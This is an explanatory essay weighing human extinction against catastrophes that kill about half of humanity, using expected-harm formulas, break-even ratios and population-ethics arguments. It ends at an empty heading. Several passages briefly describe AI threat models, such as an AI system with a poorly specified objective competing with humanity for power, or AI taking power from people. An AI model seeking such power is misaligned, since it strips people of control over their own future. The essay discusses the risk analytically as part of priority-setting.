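# Preventing Human Extinction or Preventing More Likely Mass-Death Catastrophes

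## The two outcomes and when each causes more expected harm

Some disasters could kill everyone. Others, which researchers generally think are more likely, could kill a large share of humanity but leave billions alive. People who put money or a career into preventing such disasters may have to choose between reducing a small chance that everyone dies and a larger chance that about half of humanity dies. The better choice depends partly on facts, such as the two probabilities and whether survivors would rebuild. It also depends on how much it matters that future generations exist, which people can disagree about even when they agree on all the facts.

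Both outcomes lie far outside human experience. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so the death of half of humanity would mean about 4.1 billion deaths. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, according to Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025). To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Some climate modellers estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people once crops failed, though others expect far less smoke and a milder outcome. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war unlikely to cause extinction directly, and knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic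 could do it. The review describes three routes from artificial intelligence (AI) to global catastrophe, and losing control of a system more capable than people is the one most directly linked to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh also suggests that the greatest direct risk of extinction may plausibly come from technologies that nobody has developed yet.

### Terms

Extinction here means the death of every human being. A half-population catastrophe is an event that kills roughly half of all people and leaves billions of survivors.

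"Global catastrophe" is a broader category, and writers set very different thresholds for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one threshold of 10 million deaths (or $10 trillion in damage) and another of 10% of the world's population. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, require at least 5 billion deaths. A disaster that killed half of humanity today would meet the first two thresholds but not the third.

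The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of that happening. Extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but so would a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, documents how often people say "existential risk" when they mean the risk of extinction, and recommends saying "extinction" in those cases. The confusion matters here because a catastrophe that killed half the population would be existential if the survivors never recovered, even though billions of people lived through it. An eventual recovery, even after many millennia, would mean it was not existential.

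The gap between existential risk and extinction risk may be especially wide for AI. Replying to Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill thought that if AI took power from humanity, the human species would have a better than even chance of surviving past 2100, perhaps 80% or more. Another commenter thought extinction was more likely. Estimates of existential risk from AI can include outcomes in which humans lose power but survive, so they shouldn't be read as the probability that everyone dies.

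Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority; strong longtermism holds that it should be *the* key priority. Hutchinson reports that longtermists have recently shifted some attention from extinction to dangers that would leave people alive, such as an extreme concentration of power.

Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance of extinction today amounts to 82 million expected deaths, and so does a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills half the population. That figure leaves out what people suffer before they die, what survivors suffer afterwards, and everyone who would have been born later. A person's ranking of the two outcomes by deaths can reverse when they rank them by suffering or by lost generations.

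### Extinction risk without moral philosophy

*Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, written in 2022 by the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, argues that the case for preventing extinction can be made without philosophical claims about future people. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Introductions to it at the time often began by claiming that future people count as much as present ones, and that enormous numbers of them might live. Nanda thought this was a needless obstacle for newcomers and proposed relying on either of two claims about probability: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, or that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda argued that either claim is enough to justify a career spent on the problem under most reasonable moral outlooks.

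Nanda's own moral views make the proposal more interesting than marketing advice. Nanda is sceptical of total utilitarianism, gives people alive now more weight than people in the distant future, and does not really identify as a longtermist, yet found that these disagreements with other effective altruists had almost no effect on what to work on. Brevity also has a practical benefit, because each extra premise gives listeners another chance to reject the argument, and the probabilities already sound strange to them.

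The argument for the AI claim is roughly as follows. Engineers can probably match and then exceed human intelligence, because evolution produced it slowly and inefficiently, under tight limits on energy and the size of a baby's head. The less intelligent species may then be in the position of gorillas, which survive essentially because people want them to, even though people bear them no malice. Engineers also find it hard to specify the right objective for an AI system. A system with superhuman skills, the ability to plan, and an understanding of what power over people would bring it might have reason to compete with humanity for that power. Nanda treated 1% as a floor and gave a personal estimate of 10–20%, with high uncertainty.

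On biology, Nanda starts from COVID-19, which by Nanda's figure had killed 15 million people, and asks the reader to imagine the same disease with the 30% lethality of smallpox. Laboratories can make pathogens worse than natural ones, and an accident, a terrorist attack or a war could release one. Nanda is much less sure here that the result would be extinction, since it was unclear to Nanda that any pathogen could kill everyone. Part of the argument is that a disease that killed 99% of people might lead to extinction afterwards.

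Nanda called these "really weird beliefs" in 2022, but the one about AI sounds less weird now. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes it. These are personal judgements, and there is no track record of extinctions to check them against. Still, "at least 1%" is well below the figures some prominent people in the field now give in public.

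As a caveat to the post's argument, Nanda grants that there is "a much stronger case for something that kills almost all people", or for a possibly temporary collapse of civilisation, than for something that kills everyone. Extinction would have to include people as isolated as farmers in Australia, submarine crews and people in bunkers. The distinction matters a lot to longtermists but less to Nanda, to whom the collapse of civilisation already seems terrible enough to be worth a life's work. Nanda also cautions that the moral claims may matter much more after all to someone who rejects the probabilities.

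The blogger Scott Alexander made almost the same argument in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He starts from researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that is about right, badly designed AI endangers readers under about 50 and everyone they know, and nobody has to care about the year 30,000 to want to prevent that. The same goes for pandemics and nuclear war, since the projects that longtermists fund in those fields mostly aim at the next 10 to 30 years.

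Alexander then argues that a longtermist and a thoughtful short-termist, who ignores the far future, could choose differently but rarely would in practice. Suppose a donor can either save 1 billion people from poverty for certain, or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of happening and would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the first option is worth 1 billion × 0.1, or the equivalent of 100 million deaths averted. The second is worth 1% of 10 billion, also 100 million. A short-termist is indifferent, while a longtermist much prefers to prevent the war, because the war would also prevent all later generations from existing. Alexander plays down the case because nobody can in fact save a billion people from poverty with certainty, an assumption included to make the two options equal in value.

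The reply works against the example of poverty programmes, but not against smaller catastrophes. If the alternative is instead a project that prevents a different war, which has a 2% chance of happening and would kill 5 billion of the 10 billion people, the expected deaths are again 100 million and the short-termist is again indifferent. If the smaller war has a 3% chance, the short-termist prefers to prevent it, but a longtermist who expects the survivors to rebuild still prefers to prevent extinction. This comparison isn't contrived, because wars and pandemics that kill some people and spare others are what most forecasters worry about.

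One commenter under Alexander's post wrote that a short-termist who accepted such high estimates of risk would probably focus on global catastrophes rather than extinction. To someone who counts only deaths, going from 80% of humanity dead to 81% is as bad as going from 99% to 100%, so refuges designed to keep a last remnant alive lose much of their appeal. In the same discussion, MacAskill agreed that global catastrophes are enormously important even to people who care only about the next 20 years, but he called any agreement between short-termists and longtermists on what to do "a very fragile state of affairs" that new money or new evidence could end. Eli Lifland argued in a direct reply, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), that the simplified pitch may fail because a person may need to care about future people to prioritize existential risks over other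 global catastrophes.

Shulman and Thornley's version of the argument avoids the difficulty because it doesn't single out extinction. They use standard cost-benefit analysis to show that governments should do far more to prevent disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, even if future generations do not matter at all. That category includes both extinction and near-extinction. They appeal to people's concern for the distant future only to justify what they call pure longtermist goods, chiefly refuges to help civilisation recover.

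### The break-even ratio

Neither Nanda nor Alexander calculates how much more likely the smaller catastrophe must be to cause more expected harm than extinction. If the loss of everyone now alive counts as one unit of harm, and *M* is the value lost, in the same units, if humanity has no future, then extinction causes 1 + *M* units of harm. A catastrophe that kills half the population causes half a unit of immediate harm, plus a probability *r* that humanity never recovers and loses its future anyway, so its expected harm is 1/2 + *rM*.

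If *pE* is the probability of extinction and *pH* the probability of a half-population catastrophe, then:

- expected harm of extinction = *pE* × (1 + *M*)
- expected harm of a half-population catastrophe = *pH* × (1/2 + *rM*)

The two are equal when

*pH* / *pE* = (1 + *M*) / (1/2 + *rM*)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. The half-population catastrophe carries more expected harm than extinction only if it is more than that many times as likely. The probability *pH* has to cover only events that leave billions alive. Many forecasts give the chance that *at least* a given share of humanity dies, which includes extinction, so using such a figure for *pH* would count extinction on both sides.

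| Value of the future (*M*) | Chance of no recovery (*r*) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 202 |
| 100 | 1% | about 67 |
| very large | 1% | approaches 100 |
| very large | 0 | no limit |

When *M* = 0, the future and *r* both drop out of the sum. This corresponds to a strict person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people and failing to create happy people is no loss. Extinction is then exactly twice as bad as the death of half of humanity. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Gregory Lewis, 2018) estimates that in an extinction, 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years ahead of them would lose about 247 billion years of life. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity, young and old alike, would take half as many years, so the ratio would still be 2. A pandemic that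 killed mostly old people would take fewer years per death, so the ratio in life-years would be higher.

If someone values the future at nine times as much as everyone now alive (*M* = 9) and is sure that the survivors would recover, the break-even ratio is 10 divided by 1/2, or 20. Reaching this ratio doesn't require assuming trillions of descendants. One commenter on Lifland's post guessed that reducing existential risk becomes the top priority only for people who value future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. If recovery is certain, those values give break-even ratios from 22 to 202.

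When *M* is very large, the present generation makes up little of the expected harm from either outcome. If *r* is 1%, extinction is certain to destroy the future and the half-population catastrophe has a 1% chance of doing so, so the ratio of extinction's expected harm to the catastrophe's approaches 100 as *M* grows. It is about half that at *M* = 50. The general limit is 1/*r*, so a 10% chance of no recovery would lower it to 10. As long as *r* is below one half, the ratio lies between 2 and 1/*r*, whatever value is placed on the future.

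If *r* is exactly zero, the ratio has no such limit. It equals 2 × (1 + *M*), so it keeps growing with *M*. At *M* = 1 million, the ratio is just over 2 million, so any chance of extinction above about 1 in 2 million would cause more expected harm than the certainty that half of humanity dies. Few people would be comfortable with that conclusion, and it depends on complete confidence in recovery, which nobody can justify.

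Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a 1% chance, Nanda's minimum for AI, and a catastrophe that kills half the population has a 10% chance. At *M* = 0, extinction causes 82 million expected deaths and the smaller catastrophe causes 410 million, or five times the expected harm. At *M* = 9 with certain recovery, extinction causes twice the expected harm of the smaller catastrophe, though the probabilities and death tolls are unchanged. Someone who accepts Nanda's probabilities and gives future generations no weight has good reason to care about extinction, but no reason yet to put it ahead of a catastrophe that is more than twice as likely and kills half as many people.

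The formula assumes that humanity either keeps its whole future or loses all of it, and this simplification could matter a great deal. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, describe a case in between, in which a nuclear war kills 50% of the population and destroys 50% of the world's capital (its factories, machines and buildings). Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages and wealth per person stay the same. In standard economic models, parents decide how many children to have based on wages and wealth, so they have as many as they would have had without the war. The population may keep growing, but it remains permanently half of what it would have been. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of people in it, the war's total harm is 1/2 + *M*/2, and the break-even ratio is 2 for every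 value of *M*. Longtermists and short-termists would then agree on a ranking, though one that favours preventing extinction much less than longtermists usually assume. This has the same effect in the formula as setting *r* = 1/2, which suggests reading *r* more loosely, as the share of the future that humanity can expect to lose.

### Why the larger harm may not be the better project

The break-even ratio ranks harms but leaves out tractability, which is how much a given amount of money or work reduces a risk. A funder pays to make a catastrophe less likely, so a terrible risk that nobody knows how to reduce is a poor use of money.

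In a choice between funding work on one risk or the other, the break-even ratio applies to the fall in each probability that the money buys. The size of each risk matters only so far as it affects that fall. With the same invented figures, a 1% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of losing half of humanity, and *M* set at 0, the half-population catastrophe carries five times the expected harm. If a sum of money could cut the first risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, or the second by a fiftieth, to 9.8%, the first project would avert 0.1% of 8.2 billion deaths and the second 0.2% of 4.1 billion. Both come to 8.2 million, so the funder would have no reason to prefer the second project.

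Estimates of tractability are mostly guesses. Lewis assumed that a project costing $1 billion a year would reduce the risk of extinction over a century from 1% to 0.99%, and found that this would be a good buy, though probably not the best one, for someone who counts only people alive now. If the true effect were ten times smaller, each year of life saved would cost ten times as much. Lewis reasonably concludes that people whose results differ that widely disagree mostly about facts and much less about population ethics. Tractability also falls as funding grows. The commenter on Lifland's post guessed that further donations, on top of the tens of billions of dollars likely to go to existential risk in the coming decades, would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion.

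Alexandrie and Eden avoid this problem by assuming that policymakers care only about people now alive and have divided their budget so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of them. A philanthropist who cares about the long run can then ignore tractability and score each catastrophe by dividing the proportion of the long-run population lost by the proportion lost at once. Extinction scores 1 by definition. A catastrophe that kills half the population, with a 1% chance of no recovery and full recovery otherwise, scores about 0.02 when *M* is very large, so a dollar spent on preventing extinction would do about 50 times as much good. The war that permanently halves the population also scores 1.

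This shortcut is elegant, but governments do not seem to behave as it assumes. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States spends far too little on catastrophes, even judged only by its own citizens' interests. If they are right, the last dollar does not save the same number of lives everywhere, and a funder has to estimate how much each project would change each probability.

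## How much worse it is if everyone dies than if nearly everyone does

The break-even ratio depends heavily on *M*, the value of humanity's future in multiples of the loss of everyone now alive. Most arguments that *M* is very large go back to a passage in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It compares three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars, and researchers have since tested this in surveys. He himself thought the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

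Parfit's reason is that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 1% of people survive and their descendants rebuild, the war is a terrible interruption near the beginning of human history, but if nobody survives, nearly all of that history never happens. Parfit expected agreement from classical utilitarians, who would mourn the lost happiness, and from people who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world. The second group would mourn the loss of future achievements, which Parfit thought would be the highest.

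In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) compares the two losses numerically, then criticises what longtermists conclude from the comparison. If 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, they live 10<sup>19</sup> years in total. If a war killed 99% of people and recovery took up to a thousand years, just under 8 trillion of those years would be lost. If the war killed the remaining 1% too, almost all the rest would be lost, which is more than a million times as many.

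### Replacing 99% with 50%

In Parfit's version, the first step kills 99 of every 100 people and the second kills the remaining one. Someone who counts only those deaths will think the first step is 99 times worse. If the smaller war instead kills 50%, each step kills half of humanity, and the same person will think the two steps are equally bad.

If a war killed half of humanity, anyone who is sure the survivors would recover and places any value on later generations should find the second step, from half dying to everyone dying, larger than the first. In the 99% version, they would have to value the future about as much as the lives of everyone now alive to reach the same conclusion. Parfit's claim is therefore easier to accept about a war that kills half of humanity than about the one he described.

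Doubts about recovery weaken this argument. If *r* is the chance that the survivors never recover, the loss is 1/2 + *rM* in the first step and 1/2 + (1 − *r*)*M* in the second. The second loss is larger as long as *r* is below one half, which is presumably more likely with 4.1 billion survivors than with 82 million.

A thousand years is also a long time to replace half a population. If the number of survivors grew by 1% a year, it would double in about 70 years, and the total shortfall before then would be roughly 155 billion years of life. With Pettigrew's other figures unchanged, the second step would be about 65 million times as large as the first. But that ratio assumes recovery is certain, and it falls to about 100 if there is a 1% chance of no recovery.

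### How many future people count

On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of people who would otherwise never exist. *M* then depends on how many people there could be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure is at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, based on a billion people at a time, each living for a century, over a billion years. That is more than a million future lives for each person now alive. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives today.

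The figure of 10<sup>16</sup> is the number of people who could live, and the expected number may be far lower. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) report estimates of the expected number by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, but warn against taking them too seriously. The lowest estimate, which assumes humanity stays on Earth, is 10<sup>14</sup> future people, or about 10,000 for each person alive today. Allowing for small chances that people settle other star systems, or that future minds are digital, raises the estimates to between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup>.

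With a 1% chance of no recovery, this enormous range barely changes the break-even ratio, which is already 99.5 at the bottom of the range and close to its limit of 100. Someone choosing which of these two catastrophes to prevent would therefore learn far more from a better estimate of *r* than from narrowing the range.

On strict person-affecting views, *M* is zero. Schmidt and Barrett note that some philosophers go further and hold that extinction would be good if we set aside its effects on people alive today, usually because they give priority to suffering.

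Both the total view and strict person-affecting views have implications that most people reject. The total view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any 10 billion people with superb lives, some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Person-affecting views face what he called the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later. Because the policy also changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born, the victims would never have existed without it. If their lives were worth living despite the catastrophe, the policy was worse for nobody, so a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to object to it.

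Averaging wellbeing instead of adding it up does not solve the problem. Parfit imagines a disease that makes nearly everyone sterile, with only enough antidote for France, whose people would have been the best off in the world anyway. The other nations die out and the French become slightly worse off, but the average quality of future lives rises, so on the average view this is the better outcome. Parfit called that absurd, and admitted he had not found a theory that solved all these problems.

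### Views between zero and an enormous number

Many people who care about extinction hold a view between the two extremes. In a discussion under the post on simplifying effective altruist pitches, Nanda was convinced that extinction is at least 10 times worse than a temporary collapse of civilisation, "but maybe not 10^10x worse". If recovery is certain, a factor of 10 corresponds to an *M* of 4 when the collapse kills half of humanity and about 9 when it kills nearly everyone.

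Other reasons for giving extinction extra weight don't involve counting future people. Toby Ord also looks to the past, because each generation inherits a chain of some 10,000 generations and a person may feel a special duty not to belong to the one that breaks it. Other philosophers point to projects that would never be finished, or to the end of every nation, culture and family. Parfit's lovers of art and science also have such a reason, at least if they value the best achievements more than the number of people who enjoy them.

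Extinction would destroy these things whether the future would have held 10<sup>14</sup> people or 10<sup>45</sup>, so they can justify an *M* that is large but not astronomical. However, nobody has a good way to put a number on them. A catastrophe that killed half the population could also destroy some of them, such as particular nations and languages, if the deaths fell mainly in a few regions.

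A more formal way to limit *M* is to suppose that value has a ceiling, so that adding happy people always makes the world better, but by less and less as the total grows. MacAskill and Guive Assadi give this idea some intuitive support in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe a society of 100 billion wonderfully happy people, with little suffering and a restored natural world. They think that, by common-sense standards, no better future could justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of the better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If they're right, the best possible future is less than 1,000 times as good as the society they describe.

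They still reject the ceiling on goodness. It makes the value of saving humanity today depend on how many people lived in ancient societies or live on other planets, which seems irrelevant. Parfit objected to using average well-being on similar grounds, saying that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether to have children. They also doubt that badness has a limit. If only goodness has one, even a small chance of a hellish future could make survival bad in expectation.

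One can also count future people but give their wellbeing less weight, most simply by discounting it at a fixed rate each year. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, calculates that if each year's goods count 99.99% as much as those of the year before, present interests outweigh those of people a million years from now by more than 10<sup>43</sup> to one. Riedener thinks such discounting is a mistake, and asks readers to imagine that the universe freezes at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. People would still have just as much reason to buy a present for a birthday "tomorrow".

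Weaker personal ties don't justify enough of a discount either. People in the far future are strangers, but so are most people alive today, and everyone agrees that a quadrillion living strangers would matter enormously. Riedener instead argues for a discount on the grounds that lives in a million years will probably be so unlike ours that we cannot really appreciate what is good in them, and that devoting ourselves to them would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful. This argument depends on a contested theory of what makes a life go well, and Riedener still thinks people should do much more for the far future than they do now. It supports a smaller *M*, but it isn't obvious how much smaller.

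### Whether humanity would last long anyway

Even on the total view, *M* is huge only if humanity would otherwise survive for a very long time. *High risk, low reward* (2023), by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenges that assumption without disputing anyone's ethics. Many people who think preventing extinction is astronomically important also think the risk is high. Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every later century is about as dangerous, humanity probably has only a few centuries left, even if it avoids one particular catastrophe.

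Let each century of human existence be worth *v*, and let *q* be the risk of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *q*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *q*) + *v*(1 − *q*)² + … = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *q* to (1 − *f*)*q*, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through the century by *fq*. If humanity does get through, it gains this century plus the expected value of all later ones, which add up to *v*/*q*. The project is therefore worth

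*fq* × *v*/*q* = *fv*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth exactly one century.

Measuring projects by the percentage points of risk they remove makes high risk look even worse. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years if the risk is 0.2%, but only six months if it is 20%.

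A century with 8.2 billion people alive contains 820 billion years of life. That is about three times what everyone now alive would lose if they have 32.5 years left on average, as Lewis estimated. With a constant 20% risk of extinction each century, extinction now would eliminate five such centuries in expectation, or about 15 times the loss to the living. That makes *M* about 14, compared with nearly 40 million for Pettigrew's billion-year future. Someone who accepts the total view but is very pessimistic about survival therefore ends up close to Nanda's position.

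Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the larger value. If each century is better than the last, with value growing in proportion to time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries like this one. A project that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of one. These benefits are considerable but far smaller than 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

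The reply that works best is that the danger may be temporary. People have acquired the technology to destroy themselves before learning to control it, and if they get through this "time of perils", the risk may fall sharply. Suppose that it stays at *q* for *N* centuries and then drops for good, leaving a safer world with an expected value of *V*<sub>safe</sub>. The same project is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fq*(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *V*<sub>safe</sub>

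The first part can never exceed *fv*. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones, times the value of the safer world. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, a 10% cut in this century's risk has these values, in centuries of human existence:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
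| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The danger has to pass quickly, and the risk after that has to be very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

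Even the risk in the bottom row, 0.01% per century, gives humanity an expected future of only about a million years, well short of Parfit's billion. For an expected future of a billion years, the risk would have to fall to around 1 in 10 million per century.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how that would make the risk thousands of times smaller. Uniting countries that each hold at least 5% of the world's population would give a government at most 20 times as many people to protect. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and safety more, so a society that divided its resources optimally would eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come more from new technology than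 from consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. Countries also don't divide their resources optimally, because each would rather let the others pay for global safety.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Some people hope space settlement will end that period by making it harder for one disaster to reach everyone. Ben Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's post, pointed out that if scattered settlements can keep humanity alive indefinitely, they may preserve its ideas and social structures indefinitely too. Extinction would then not be the only event of this century with permanent effects.

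These objections are good reasons not to be confident that the risk will fall, but even a fairly small chance that it will matters. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the best case in the table and a 90% chance to a constant 20% risk. The project is then worth about 16 centuries in expectation, or 160 times its value if the risk is sure to stay constant. A person has to be nearly certain that the danger will last to put *M* as low as 14. Schmidt and Barrett describe a more moderate position, suggested by the economist Tyler Cowen, in which the yearly risk of extinction is high enough that people should mainly consider the next few thousand years. Three thousand years at the present population would make *M* about 90.

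### Surviving or having a better future

A long future might still be a poor one. MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) argues that improving the future, given that humanity survives, is "in the same ballpark of priority" as ensuring its survival. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century by how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best it could achieve.

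In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of survival is 80% and the future, if we survive, is worth 10% of the best possible one, so the expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as removing all the risk.

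The multiplication is right, but it compares two complete solutions that nobody knows how to achieve. MacAskill accepts that improving the future is probably harder to make progress on, and a summary of his essays quotes him calling this "the strongest argument against" his position. The 10% is also his illustrative figure, and someone who expects survivors to build a nearly ideal world will see much less to gain from improving the future.

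MacAskill and Assadi take the argument further by arguing against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. They imagine a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make civilisation more authoritarian and 5% less valuable. Following maxipok would mean creating this government, but that would be a mistake on expected value, because a certain 95% of the original value is worse than a 99% chance of all of it.

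They think the rule works only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. Some people expect any decent civilisation to discover what is right and act on it. The authors answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care. They also expect different groups to divide up the resources of space. If some groups used their share well and others wasted it, the value of that future would fall between the two extremes.

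One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, pointed out that Bostrom had offered a rule of thumb, so counterexamples don't refute it, and that the authors hadn't shown that people who dropped it would do better. The same commenter suspected that most ways of locking in a bad future would destroy over 90% of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another argued that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last for ever. These points seem to me strong defences of a working rule, though they don't refute the world-government example.

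Hutchinson worries instead that attempts to shape the distant future usually lose their effect within centuries, whereas extinction lasts. MacAskill replied that he sees a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. His first estimate is so low partly because he expects AI to spread through space even if it takes power from humanity. He also thinks that if a biological catastrophe killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. For anyone who agrees and values what such successors would do, *M* for extinction is lower, because some of the future's value would survive.

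MacAskill's argument also applies to catastrophes that fall short of extinction. A war that killed half of humanity might leave the survivors with harsher governments or worse values, even if population and wealth recovered completely. If those changes permanently made the future 5% less valuable, they would have the same effect in the formula as a 5% chance of no recovery, and the break-even ratio could never rise above 20.

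## How suffering changes the comparison

Extinction causes twice as many deaths as a catastrophe that kills half the population, and it usually eliminates more of humanity's future too. It may still cause less short-term suffering, because it leaves no survivors to starve, fall ill or grieve. The smaller catastrophe leaves about 4 billion survivors, most of whom will have lost someone they loved.

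Suppose the world has 8 billion people. In a fast extinction, each person suffers severely for 0.05 years, or about 18 days. In a famine that kills half of them, each victim suffers severely for 0.25 years and each survivor for 2 years. These durations are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Deaths | Victims' suffering | Survivors' suffering | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
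| Fast extinction | 8 billion | 0.4 billion years | none | 0.4 billion years |
| Famine | 4 billion | 1 billion years | 8 billion years | 9 billion years |

The famine causes half as many deaths as extinction but 22.5 times as much suffering, nearly all of it among survivors. If only deaths count, the famine has to be twice as likely as extinction to be equally bad in expectation. It causes more expected suffering, however, even if extinction is 20 times as likely. With the invented probabilities used earlier, 1% for extinction and 10% for the smaller catastrophe, the famine causes 5 times the expected deaths and 225 times the expected suffering.

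The total depends mostly on the two years of suffering assumed for survivors, a figure that is hard to defend because it varies with how soon harvests and trade recover. Adding up years also treats a year of grief as equal to a year of starvation, which few people would accept.

### When the ranking reverses

The famine causes more suffering whenever its victims and survivors suffer more on average than people in the extinction. Here they suffer for an average of 1.125 years, so extinction causes more suffering if people suffer for an average of more than about 13 and a half months. A slow extinction could easily cause that much. For example, if the famine never ended, and the 4 billion people who outlived its first victims struggled on for three years before dying too, the total would be 13 billion years of suffering.

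A quicker recovery can also reverse the ranking, but only if the extinction isn't too fast:

| Severe suffering per person in the extinction | Suffering per survivor at which the famine equals it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 years | none: the famine's victims alone suffer more |
| 0.5 years | 0.75 years |
| 1 year | 1.75 years |
| 2 years | 3.75 years |

The smaller catastrophe might also kill quickly. If a pandemic killed half of humanity with 18 days of suffering per victim, it would cause more suffering than the fast extinction if each survivor suffered severely for more than 18 days, which bereavement alone could cause.

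Extinction could cause great suffering even if nobody died early. David Benatar, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), considers what would happen if everyone stopped having children. The last people would grow old with nobody younger to grow crops, run hospitals or bury the dead. In Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018), Kenton Engel objects that Benatar treats these people as one group, when the poorest would run out of doctors and food long before the rich. If the last billion people each suffered severely for ten years, that would be 10 billion years of severe suffering, more than in the famine. Benatar doubts that the last people would suffer more than many people in every generation already do.

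### Weighing suffering against death

Most people care about both deaths and suffering, so they need a way to weigh one against the other. If people have 32.5 years left on average, as Lewis estimates, extinction would take away 260 billion years of life and the famine 130 billion. If a year of severe suffering is as bad as losing a year of life, the break-even ratio falls only from 2 to about 1.9. The famine becomes as bad as extinction only if a year of severe suffering is about 15 times as bad as losing a year of life.

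That calculation gives future generations no value. For someone who thinks the future is worth nine times as much as everyone now alive, and is sure the survivors would recover, the figure rises from 15 to nearly 290. Short-term suffering therefore changes the ranking of the two events only for people who strongly prioritize it over loss of life. It affects the ranking of the risks more, because the famine may also be much more likely.

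### Philosophers who give suffering priority

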